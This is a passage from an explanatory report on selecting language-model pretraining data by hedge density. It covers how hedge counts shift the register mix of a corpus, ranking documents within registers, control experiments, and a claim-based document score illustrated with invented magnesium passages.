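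They again judged a model's confidence by whether its repeated answers contradicted each other. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used that average to predict its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 for new questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 for questions from a different set. A user who learned what a model's "likely" meant in one subject could therefore be misled in another. The averages for different hedges were also close together, although the models' confidence in individual answers usually covered almost the whole scale.

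Most models consistently distinguished hedging from not hedging, but the order of their hedges was less consistent from one set of questions to the next. When Liu and Cohan included sentences with no hedge as a category, the correlation between the orders was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they left those sentences out, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, still kept its order.

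Larger models in the same family used each hedge more consistently, but their confidence differed even less from one hedge to another than smaller models' did. Liu and Cohan studied only models that had already been trained on human feedback, so their results can't show whether the models never learned to separate "possibly" from "probably" in pretraining, or did learn to before later training blurred the difference.

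## How would selecting for hedges change the kinds of text in a training corpus?

Selecting hedged documents would change a model even if it learned nothing from the hedges themselves, because some kinds of writing contain far more hedges than others. Recipes give direct instructions such as "melt the butter", while philosophy papers use "perhaps" on almost every page. Hedge density is therefore partly a measure of register, so a developer who ranks documents by it will get more philosophy and fewer recipes, even if she didn't intend to change the mix.

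### Which kinds of writing hedge most?

The clearest figures come from research articles. Hyland's average of 14.6 hedges per thousand words covers eight disciplines that differ widely:

| Discipline | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 |
| Biology | 13.6 |
| Sociology | 13.3 |
| Mechanical engineering | 9.6 |
| Physics | 9.6 |
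| Electrical engineering | 8.2 |

Takimoto's *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles* also found many hedges in philosophy and few in the natural sciences.

Suppose a developer has the same amount of text from each of Hyland's disciplines and weights each discipline by its hedge density. Marketing, philosophy and applied linguistics together grow from 37.5 to 51 per cent of the corpus, while physics and the two engineering disciplines shrink from 37.5 to 25 per cent.

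That might be a good trade if marketing researchers were simply more candid about their doubts than physicists, but Hyland gives other reasons for the gap. Physicists tend to work on well-defined problems for readers who know the earlier research, so they can take a lot for granted. Marketing researchers study people, have less control over what happens, and write for a more varied audience they have to persuade. Some of their extra hedges probably report greater uncertainty, while others are part of how they argue.

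Hedging also depends on how settled a claim is. In three disciplines that Hyland compared, articles had almost three times as many hedges as textbooks. A biology textbook states flatly how cells make proteins, while a biology article proposes that "it therefore seems likely that these genes may contribute" to a process. Both are well calibrated, but a developer who selects for hedges will get more claims that researchers still dispute and fewer that they agree on.

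Hedging habits also change over time. In *Changing Times; Changing Texts*, Hyland (2023) compared 360 articles from four disciplines. Between 1965 and 2015, hedges became 36 per cent rarer in applied linguistics and 21 per cent rarer in sociology, but 14 per cent more common in biology and 8 per cent more common in electrical engineering. A hedge score would therefore tend to favour older papers in applied linguistics and newer ones in biology.

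### Conversation and small print

People hedge in conversation too, but with different words. The linguist Douglas Biber developed multi-dimensional analysis, a method that counts dozens of linguistic features in many texts and looks for groups that rise and fall together. In his 1988 study, hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of" tended to occur alongside contractions and the words "I" and "you", all of which are typical of conversation. Counting these hedges therefore partly measures how conversational a text is.

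Biber and his colleagues later measured two of these phrases, "kind of" and "sort of", in a collection of 40 million words. According to *This is kind of / sort of interesting*, they found both more often in conversation than in academic prose. "Kind of" appeared more than 1,000 times per million words in American English and more than 200 times in British English. A program that searches for "kind of" will also count "What kind of dog is that?", where it isn't a hedge.

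So the kinds of text selected depend heavily on the word list. The twelve hedges that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted include neither "sort of" nor "suggests". Adding "sort of" would favour informal writing, and adding "suggests" would favour research.

Figures for speech may not apply to online forums, because people who post on a forum can edit what they write and can't hear a listener's doubts. *Orality on the Searchable Web* notes that little research has tested whether chatty web pages really resemble speech. It is safer to use studies that analyze web pages directly, as Biber and Egbert do with multi-dimensional analysis in *Register Variation on the Searchable Web*.

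Selection could also change whose writing a model is trained on. *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* reports that people using English as a lingua franca, a shared language between speakers of different mother tongues, hedged most often but with less variety. If the same is true in writing, selecting for hedges would favour these people's texts for a language habit that may have nothing to do with how unsure they are.

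Legal and medical disclaimers contain another group of hedges, such as "results may vary", and can give a short page a high hedge rate even when the rest of it is confident. Suppose an online shop praises a vitamin pill in 200 confident words, then adds a 50-word disclaimer that uses "may" four times. The page has 16 hedges per thousand words, more than the average research article in Hyland's data.

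A developer can remove disclaimers before scoring a page. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used a language model to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 web documents. The model put 0.91 per cent of the lines in categories for legal and administrative text, which the researchers treat as low quality. The documents had already been through standard filters, so the raw web may contain more. The researchers also treat bibliographical references, 2.67 per cent of the lines, as low quality, but deleting those would remove the sources that let a reader check a phrase like "studies suggest". A developer should therefore exclude disclaimers from the score but leave the references in the text.

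### A worked example with two trillion tokens

How much the mix could change depends on how much text each register contains. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the English part of HPLT, a large public collection of web pages. A program labelled each page by register. The table uses five of these registers to illustrate what would happen if a developer kept only documents with at least ten hedges per thousand words.

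The pass rates (the share of each register's text that the developer keeps) are assumptions, because the counts above cover research articles and conversation, not these web registers. They are based on a guess that people hedge more when they discuss or argue than when they describe or instruct.

| Register | Tokens (billions) | Assumed pass rate | Tokens kept (billions) | Share before | Share after |
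|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description, such as wikis | 695 | 10% | 69.5 | 34% | 17% |
| Narrative, such as news and blogs | 545 | 15% | 81.8 | 26% | 20% |
| Opinion, such as reviews and sermons | 416 | 30% | 124.8 | 20% | 31% |
| Discussion forums | 314 | 40% | 125.6 | 15% | 31% |
| Instructions, such as recipes | 100 | 5% | 5.0 | 5% | 1% |

Filtering for hedges raises opinion and discussion from 35 to 62 per cent of the corpus, and informational description falls by half. Upweighting changes the mix less because it keeps every document. If the developer made the passing documents appear four times as often and left the rest alone, opinion and discussion would reach 45 per cent.

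The new share of any register after filtering is

old share × (register's pass rate / average pass rate).

On average, about 20 per cent of text passes the filter here, so a register's share of the corpus grows if more than 20 per cent of its text passes. If only 10 per cent of forum text passed, perhaps because the word list left out "sort of" and "I guess", discussion would shrink from 15 to 10 per cent of the corpus instead of doubling. The developer can't know which will happen until she measures hedge density in her own documents with her own list. Some pages also have two register labels, so the token counts may overlap.

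### What different registers do to a model

Myntti and colleagues collected these figures to find out how much register matters in pretraining. They trained a series of models with the same design and 1.71 billion parameters, each on about 100 billion tokens. One was trained on a random sample of the whole HPLT collection. Others were trained on text from a single register, repeated where there was too little of it, or on equal parts of several registers. They then averaged each model's accuracy over nine tests of common sense, science and general knowledge.

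| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal parts of four kinds: instructions, description, opinion, and pages that both instruct and inform | 47.5% |
| The same, plus narrative | 47.2% |
| The same, plus narrative and discussion | 46.4% |
| Pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| The whole collection | 45.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
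| Discussion | 43.1% |
| News alone | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |

The whole collection beat every register except the hybrid class, pages that the labelling program classified as both instructive and informational. News did surprisingly badly, given that developers often think of it as high-quality text, and opinion did surprisingly well. When Myntti and colleagues left opinion out of the best mix, accuracy fell from 47.5 to 46.6 per cent.

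A ranking makes these gaps look larger than they are. After only 2 billion tokens the models already scored between 32 and 35 per cent, so the whole range is narrow. The researchers also trained only one model on each dataset, so a second run might reverse the order of two models that are half a point apart. The gap of nearly six points between news and the best mix is harder to attribute to chance.

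The results suggest that selecting for hedges could both help and hurt a model. In the worked example, the developer's corpus gained opinion, which seems to help, and discussion, which seems to hurt when it displaces better registers. It lost informational description, which produced the best single-register results on the science exams and on a broad test of academic knowledge. It also lost most of its instructions, which were among the most useful texts for questions about physical objects. A model trained on this corpus might therefore reason better about people but do worse on science, and its overall score would not show that a change in register was responsible.

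All nine tests measure capability, not honesty. A model that has to choose among given answers can't say "probably" or admit that it doesn't know. Training on a corpus could therefore lower these scores while improving how the model expresses doubt, or raise them while making the model more evasive.

### Filters that select more than their designers intended

Ordinary quality filters already have this problem. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) applied the kind of filter used for GPT-3 to articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, and its scores didn't correspond to how factual a text was. *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters using web authors' descriptions of themselves. Some supposed quality filters in effect selected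 by topic, and filters for English missed some English pages from certain parts of the world.

A filter can also remove a whole genre because it shares a feature with bad writing. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pages on sensitive subjects such as war and protest often scored as toxic, but these subjects had the third-highest share of high-quality pages, many of them news reports. Removing toxic pages would therefore remove good journalism, and removing hedged pages would remove good textbooks in the same way.

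Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, measured how many of 39.1 billion web documents pass a standard set of cleaning rules. With the usual thresholds, 32.6 per cent did. One rule discards pages where letters make up too little of the text, which removes garbled pages but also mathematics. When Li and colleagues loosened or dropped several rules and exempted technical subjects, 87.3 per cent passed. This shows how much a rule designed for ordinary prose can discard from other kinds of writing, though the extra documents may not all have been worth having, and the team's own later filter removed about a third of them.

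Li and colleagues also compared the topics in samples of 50 million documents from several corpora. The top three topics made up 48.2 per cent of the sample from FineWeb-Edu, whose developers selected pages for educational value, and 26.5 per cent of the sample from Li and colleagues' new corpus. FineWeb-Edu still scored higher on Li and colleagues' own measure of quality, which suggests that a filter can do what its designers intended and also narrow the corpus. The comparison has limits, because Li and colleagues were promoting their own corpus and sorted documents by topic, not register. A page about health could be a textbook chapter, a forum thread or an advertisement.

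The final mix of text also depends on which other filters a developer uses and the order in which she runs them. One of Li and colleagues' filters removed pages from online communities at well above the average rate. A developer who ran it before selecting for hedges would have fewer forum posts left to choose from.

### Ranking documents within each register

The simplest remedy is for the developer to rank documents within each register, forum threads against forum threads and wiki pages against wiki pages, and keep the same top percentage of each instead of applying one threshold to everything. The table applies both methods to two registers from the worked example.

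| Billions of tokens | Discussion | Informational description | Discussion's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 314 | 695 | 31% |
| At least ten hedges per 1,000 words | 125.6 | 69.5 | 64% |
| Top 20% of each register | 62.8 | 139.0 | 31% |

The two methods keep about the same amount of text, but only ranking within registers leaves the mix of registers unchanged. They also select some different documents. A forum thread with twelve hedges per thousand words passes the single threshold, but it misses the top fifth of its register if 30 per cent of forum text has a higher density. A museum's page about a disputed painting has only nine hedges per thousand words and fails the threshold. Ranking would include it if only 15 per cent of informational text had a higher density.

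There is little direct evidence for selecting text within each source separately. Parmar and colleagues tested this with a method that selects web pages resembling Wikipedia and books. A model scored 54.71 when trained on pages selected within each source and 54.44 when trained on pages selected across the whole corpus. The difference is tiny, and both sources were snapshots of the same web archive, so the test did not compare different registers.

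In another experiment, Parmar and colleagues sorted pages into groups and adjusted how often the model trained on each one. Groups based on quality worked better when made separately within each snapshot (57.88 against 57.19). Groups based on type of text, the closest thing to register, worked better when the snapshots were pooled (57.31 against 56.69). The researchers conclude that a trait of a document, such as quality, should be handled within sources. Hedging is such a trait, which would support ranking within groups. But toxicity is also such a trait, and grouping by it worked better with the snapshots pooled, although both versions did worse than no adjustment.

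Ranking within registers also has drawbacks. The developer needs a program to label every document, and she has to decide where to put the documents that get no label or several. These include the hybrid pages that did so well for Myntti and colleagues, which don't fit in one list.

A developer can keep the mix of text steady by selecting the most heavily hedged fifth of each register, but this takes the same share from registers with few useful hedges. The selected recipes may be mostly ones with allergy warnings, while many thoughtful forum threads just miss the cut. If forum users express their doubts better than recipe writers do, the developer loses some good examples.

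Even if the developer keeps each register's share of the corpus fixed, selecting for hedges can change the mix of texts within a register. Research articles might all count as one register, for example, but marketing papers hedge more than twice as often as electrical engineering papers. The developer could rank each discipline separately, and then each decade within each discipline, but every split leaves fewer documents to rank in each group and gives the labelling program more chances to make a mistake.

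### Quotas and matched controls

A developer who doesn't want the source's mix of registers can set a quota for each one. She might make instructions a tenth of the hedged text because they help with physical reasoning, then take the best-scoring documents in each register until she has filled its quota. This gives her more control, but a small register can run out. In the worked example, only 5 billion tokens of instructions passed the threshold. To fill a quota of 20 billion, she would have to use each document four times or accept documents with fewer hedges. Myntti and colleagues cite research in which up to four repetitions did little harm, so a much larger quota would be risky. She also has to justify the quotas, and there is no agreement on how much of a corpus should be recipes.

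Neither ranking nor quotas will tell her whether the hedges made any difference to the model. For that she needs a control, and the simplest experiment uses three models trained on equal amounts of text:

- the first on a random sample of the original corpus;
- the second on the documents with the most hedges;
- the third on random documents with the same mix of registers as the second.

Any difference between the first and third models probably comes from the change in registers, while any difference between the second and third comes from something else about the hedged documents. Without the third model, a developer who saw better common sense in the second might credit the hedges when the cause was the extra opinion text.

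She can make the third model a closer match by also pairing documents by topic, length and date. Each hedged forum thread about back pain would then be paired with a thread of similar length on the same topic that has few hedges. The most heavily hedged documents may be hard to match. But if she pairs only documents whose subjects are equally uncertain, she removes any benefit the model might get from seeing more writing about uncertain subjects, which may be part of what she hoped to gain.

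Training each of Myntti and colleagues' small models took about 10,750 hours of processor time. At that rate, training three models would take about 32,000 hours, and training each one three times to separate real effects from chance would take nearly 97,000.

The closest match for a hedged document is a copy of it without the hedges. "The chimney is probably stable" becomes "The chimney is stable", and the register, topic and author stay the same. But the surveyor who wrote the original was only 70 per cent sure. A model trained on such copies would learn from text that overstates what its writers knew, so the comparison would compare hedging with overconfidence rather than with ordinary plain writing.

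## How should a document score treat hedges?

A developer can use control models to check whether her selection of documents helped, but she must first decide what to select. She could reward hedges, penalise them, or ignore their number and have a language model judge how well each document supports its main claims.

### Four questions about each claim

A claim-judging score can use the same tests as the four sentences about Mill Road. The judge picks out a document's main claims and asks about each:

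1. Does the text name the source? (First-hand knowledge counts, such as researchers reporting their own trial.)
2. If the text hedges the claim, does it give a reason for the doubt?
3. Does the strength of the claim fit the evidence the text cites?
4. Could a known procedure show the claim to be false? (The judge ignores the hedge here, or every "may" would fail.)

A plain claim skips the question about doubt. Each claim's score is the number of yes answers divided by the number of questions asked, and

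document score = sum of the claim scores / number of main claims.

Here are four invented passages, each 40 words long:

- **Research abstract:** "We gave 60 adults with insomnia magnesium or a placebo for eight weeks. The magnesium group fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average. Magnesium may therefore help with insomnia, but 14 participants dropped out, so the benefit could be smaller."
- **Risk statement:** "Sales of our magnesium tablets may fall. Customers might buy fewer supplements, and competitors could lower their prices. Regulators may also restrict our advertising. These and other factors, some of them possibly outside our control, could affect our future results."
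- **"Experts say" paragraph:** "Experts say magnesium is one of the best natural remedies for insomnia. Studies have shown that it improves sleep, and many doctors now recommend it. Some people may need to take it for several weeks before they notice a difference."
- **Confident post:** "Magnesium cures insomnia. It works for everyone, and it works within a week. I can't believe that people still waste their money on sleeping pills. Don't listen to anyone who tells you that magnesium still needs a lot more research."

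A judge could reasonably answer the questions like this:

| Main claim | Source? | Reason for doubt? | Strength fits? | Could be shown false? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract: the magnesium group fell asleep sooner | yes | not asked | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| Abstract: magnesium may help | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4/4 |
| Risk statement: sales may fall | yes | no | no | no | 1/4 |
| "Experts say": one of the best remedies | no | not asked | no | no | 0/3 |
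| "Experts say": improves sleep | no | not asked | no | yes | 1/3 |
| Post: cures insomnia | no | not asked | no | yes | 1/3 |
| Post: works for everyone within a week | no | not asked | no | yes | 1/3 |

The company is a fair source on its own sales, but it gives no date by which they might fall and lists only risks that every seller faces. The next table compares the three scores. The count uses Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list of twelve hedges.

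| Passage | Hedges | Rank if hedges count for it | Rank if hedges count against it | Claim score | Rank by claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstract | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Risk statement | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| "Experts say" paragraph | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| Confident post | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |

A score that rewards hedges ranks the risk statement first, although an investor would learn almost nothing from it. If the score penalises hedges instead, the post comes first, and the "experts say" paragraph ranks above the abstract because the list of hedges contains neither "experts say" nor "studies have shown".

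Only the claim score ranks the abstract first, but it ranks the post second, because a trial could disprove the post's claim that magnesium cures insomnia. The post's rank hardly matters if the developer keeps only documents that score above 0.5. But if she upweights documents in proportion to their scores, the model will train on the post twice as often as the "experts say" paragraph.

She could fix this by giving 0 to any claim whose strength doesn't fit its evidence. *Kurate* (2026), a system for grading scientific papers, does something similar. It adds up weighted marks to get a score from 0 to 1, but certain faults can rule a paper out as evidence whatever its score. With this fix, the abstract would keep its 1.00 and the other three passages would get 0. But the score would then depend heavily on the question that needs the most judgement.

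### What current systems measure

Some developers already record several properties of each document. The three small language models in *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) label 18 properties, including a document's length, type, writing quality, educational value, commercial bias and safety. A developer can combine these labels to select, for example, tutorials with no advertising.

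The team had several leading language models label documents in 57 languages, following a manual of about 8,000 words, and then trained the small models to reproduce those labels. On 3,000 test documents, the largest of these, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.779 for agreement with Google's Gemini-3-Pro, where 1 would be a perfect match. It can label a million documents in about 10.3 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI.

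Idahl and colleagues didn't compare the labels with human judgements, so their models may share Gemini's mistakes. They also hadn't yet tested whether selecting text by these labels produces a better language model.

None of the 18 properties covers hedging, attribution or the evidence for a claim. The closest is "reasoning indicators", which runs from "none" to "analytical". The manual suggests counting words such as "because", "therefore" and "hence". Five of them in a thousand tokens are enough for the second-highest level, so a writer could reach it by repeating "therefore".

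Comparable schemes have the same gap. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) label 14 properties, such as reasoning depth and technical correctness, but none for hedging or attribution. Twelve of the 14 come from *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). *Edu-QuRating* (2026) selects teaching material for factual accuracy, engagement and structure. A judge of factual accuracy might catch the claim that magnesium cures insomnia, but wouldn't necessarily notice that a true claim has no source.

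People who assess news have come closer. Hawke (2018), in *Credibility Signals*, a draft for a web standards group, lists whether an article acknowledges uncertainty, what kinds of source it cites, and whether it represents a source accurately. Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues (2018), in *A Structured Response to Misinformation*, had annotators apply 16 such signals to 40 articles about health and climate. Fair representation of sources correlated with experts' judgements of credibility. The team didn't list "calibration of confidence" among the signals that correlated, but with so few articles they could easily have missed a modest relationship.

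In *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) had a version of Llama 2 answer 19 questions about each news article, such as whether it lacked citations of studies or documents. A second program combined the answers to predict whether the article was misinformation. Across four collections of articles, this method had an average F-score of 0.78, compared with 0.57 when the researchers asked the model directly whether an article contained misinformation. This result supports asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one.

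The wording of the questions matters, though. Leite and colleagues mark an article down if it contains claims that explicitly lack confirmation, so a reporter who warns that the police haven't confirmed a rumour could score worse than one who prints the rumour as fact. Under Hawke's list, the same warning would count as an acknowledgement of uncertainty.

### How the claim judge could fail

The judge might mark hedges down without being told to. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave language models a question, the right answer and another model's answer to grade. Llama-3-8B recognised 95.0 per cent of one set of correct answers, but only 47.8 per cent after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". The larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 94.8 to 91.8 per cent, and human judges went by whether the answer was correct. Newer models may do better, but the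 effect of size matters to developers, who often use small models because they have so many documents to score.

A judge can also reward text for looking scholarly. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the FineWeb-Edu quality filter's decision on about 7 per cent of them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes "authority bias", in which a judge may be swayed by book references, web references or quotations from famous people. But when references were added to answers in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o-mini often called them unnecessary and lowered the score. Lowering the score would also be a fault if the writer had good reason to cite a source.

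The developer can test for both faults by adding irrelevant references to some of the documents and checking whether their scores change. She can also require the judge to quote the words that support each yes, as the annotators in Hypothesis' *How Annotation Enables Machine Learning* highlighted the passages where a news story admitted uncertainty. She should read the judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, because a judge can easily flag a text for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by their reasons to account for this.

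Even a careful judge can't tell from the document alone whether a citation supports the claim. If the confident post ended with a reference to a real sleep study, the judge would have to answer yes to the question about sources, whatever the study had found. Many of the suspected AI-written Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education examined cited sources that didn't support their claims. According to Zhang and colleagues, people have to look outside an article to judge whether it represents its sources fairly.

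A judge that can read the source may be able to tell whether it supports a claim. *InsightRAG* (2026) gives its judge the full text of the cited paper and asks whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sees only the passage that a medical answer quotes, and must choose the less generous verdict when it can't decide between two. But fetching the sources for millions of web pages would be slow, and many sources are behind paywalls or have disappeared. The developer could check a random sample to estimate how often the score is wrong, but this wouldn't correct the scores of the documents she didn't check. Judges can still make mistakes when they have the source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites research in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage didn't justify.

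Honest personal testimony can also be scored too low. Suppose somebody writes on a forum, "My father fell asleep sooner after he started taking magnesium, though he gave up coffee the same week." She says how she knows, gives a reason for doubt and claims no more than she saw. Nobody outside the family can check her claim, so she should score 3/4. A judge that expects a published source and dismisses her father's experience as an anecdote would give her 1/4, the same as the risk statement.

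Leite and colleagues count an author's personal opinions against an article. In their data, this signal was linked to misinformation in entertainment news but not in political news, and dropping it slightly improved the average result. Hawke warns that signals like these can penalise innocent people, which he calls "friendly fire". The instruction to count first-hand knowledge as a source should help, but people can invent such knowledge.

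### An experiment to test the score

To test whether the claim score is worth using, the developer could train a claim-judged model on the documents with the highest claim scores and compare it with the hedge-counted, register-matched and random models from the earlier design.

Selecting documents by hedge count and by claim score would normally produce sets with different mixes of registers, so each set would need its own control. A researcher can avoid this by selecting the claim-score set first, then filling the same quota for each register with the most heavily hedged documents. Later training should be identical for all four models.

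She then asks each model 2,000 factual questions, 20 times each, and ignores any hedges when marking the answers. A model answers a question reliably if it is right at least 18 times, and unreliably if it is right at most 10 times. She leaves out the questions in between and compares how often the model hedges in each group. Because the models will be reliable on different questions, she should repeat the comparison using only questions that fall into the same group for all four models.

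The obvious measure is the gap between the two hedging rates, but it can mislead. The table shows invented results.

| | Hedges when unreliable | Hedges when reliable | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register-matched model | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 13.5 |
| A model that hedges more everywhere | 86% | 31% | 55 points | 13.5 |
| A model that hedges more selectively | 75% | 10% | 65 points | 27 |

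The odds ratio is the odds of a hedge on unreliable questions divided by the odds on reliable ones. For the register-matched model, that is (60/40) / (10/90) = 13.5. In the second row, both odds are four times as high, as in the earlier upweighting example. The model is no better at telling the two groups of questions apart, but the gap between its hedging rates grows by five points, while the odds ratio correctly stays the same.

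If the hedge-counted model hedges more than the register-matched one but has the same odds ratio, it has learned to hedge more often but not more selectively. If the claim-judged model has the highest odds ratio, the four questions measure something that a word count doesn't.

Varshney and colleagues have run similarly designed experiments. They trained models on about 42.8 billion tokens of filtered text, ran each test twice and compared the results with those from unfiltered text. They measured reasoning, coding and knowledge, but not hedging, and two runs may be too few to detect a small change in how selectively a model hedges.

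*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) argues that a new data-selection method should be compared with less compute-intensive ones at equal total compute. Counting hedges takes almost no compute. To select the best fifth of a corpus and end up with 42.8 billion tokens, the claim judge would have to process 214 billion, or about 214 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. At propella-1's speed that would take about 2,200 hours on one H100, and a judge that has to find and assess every main claim would probably be slower. The developer should therefore also train a model on text selected by hedge count, using those hours to train on extra text. If it hedges just as selectively as the claim-judged model, she can use the hedge count and skip the judge.
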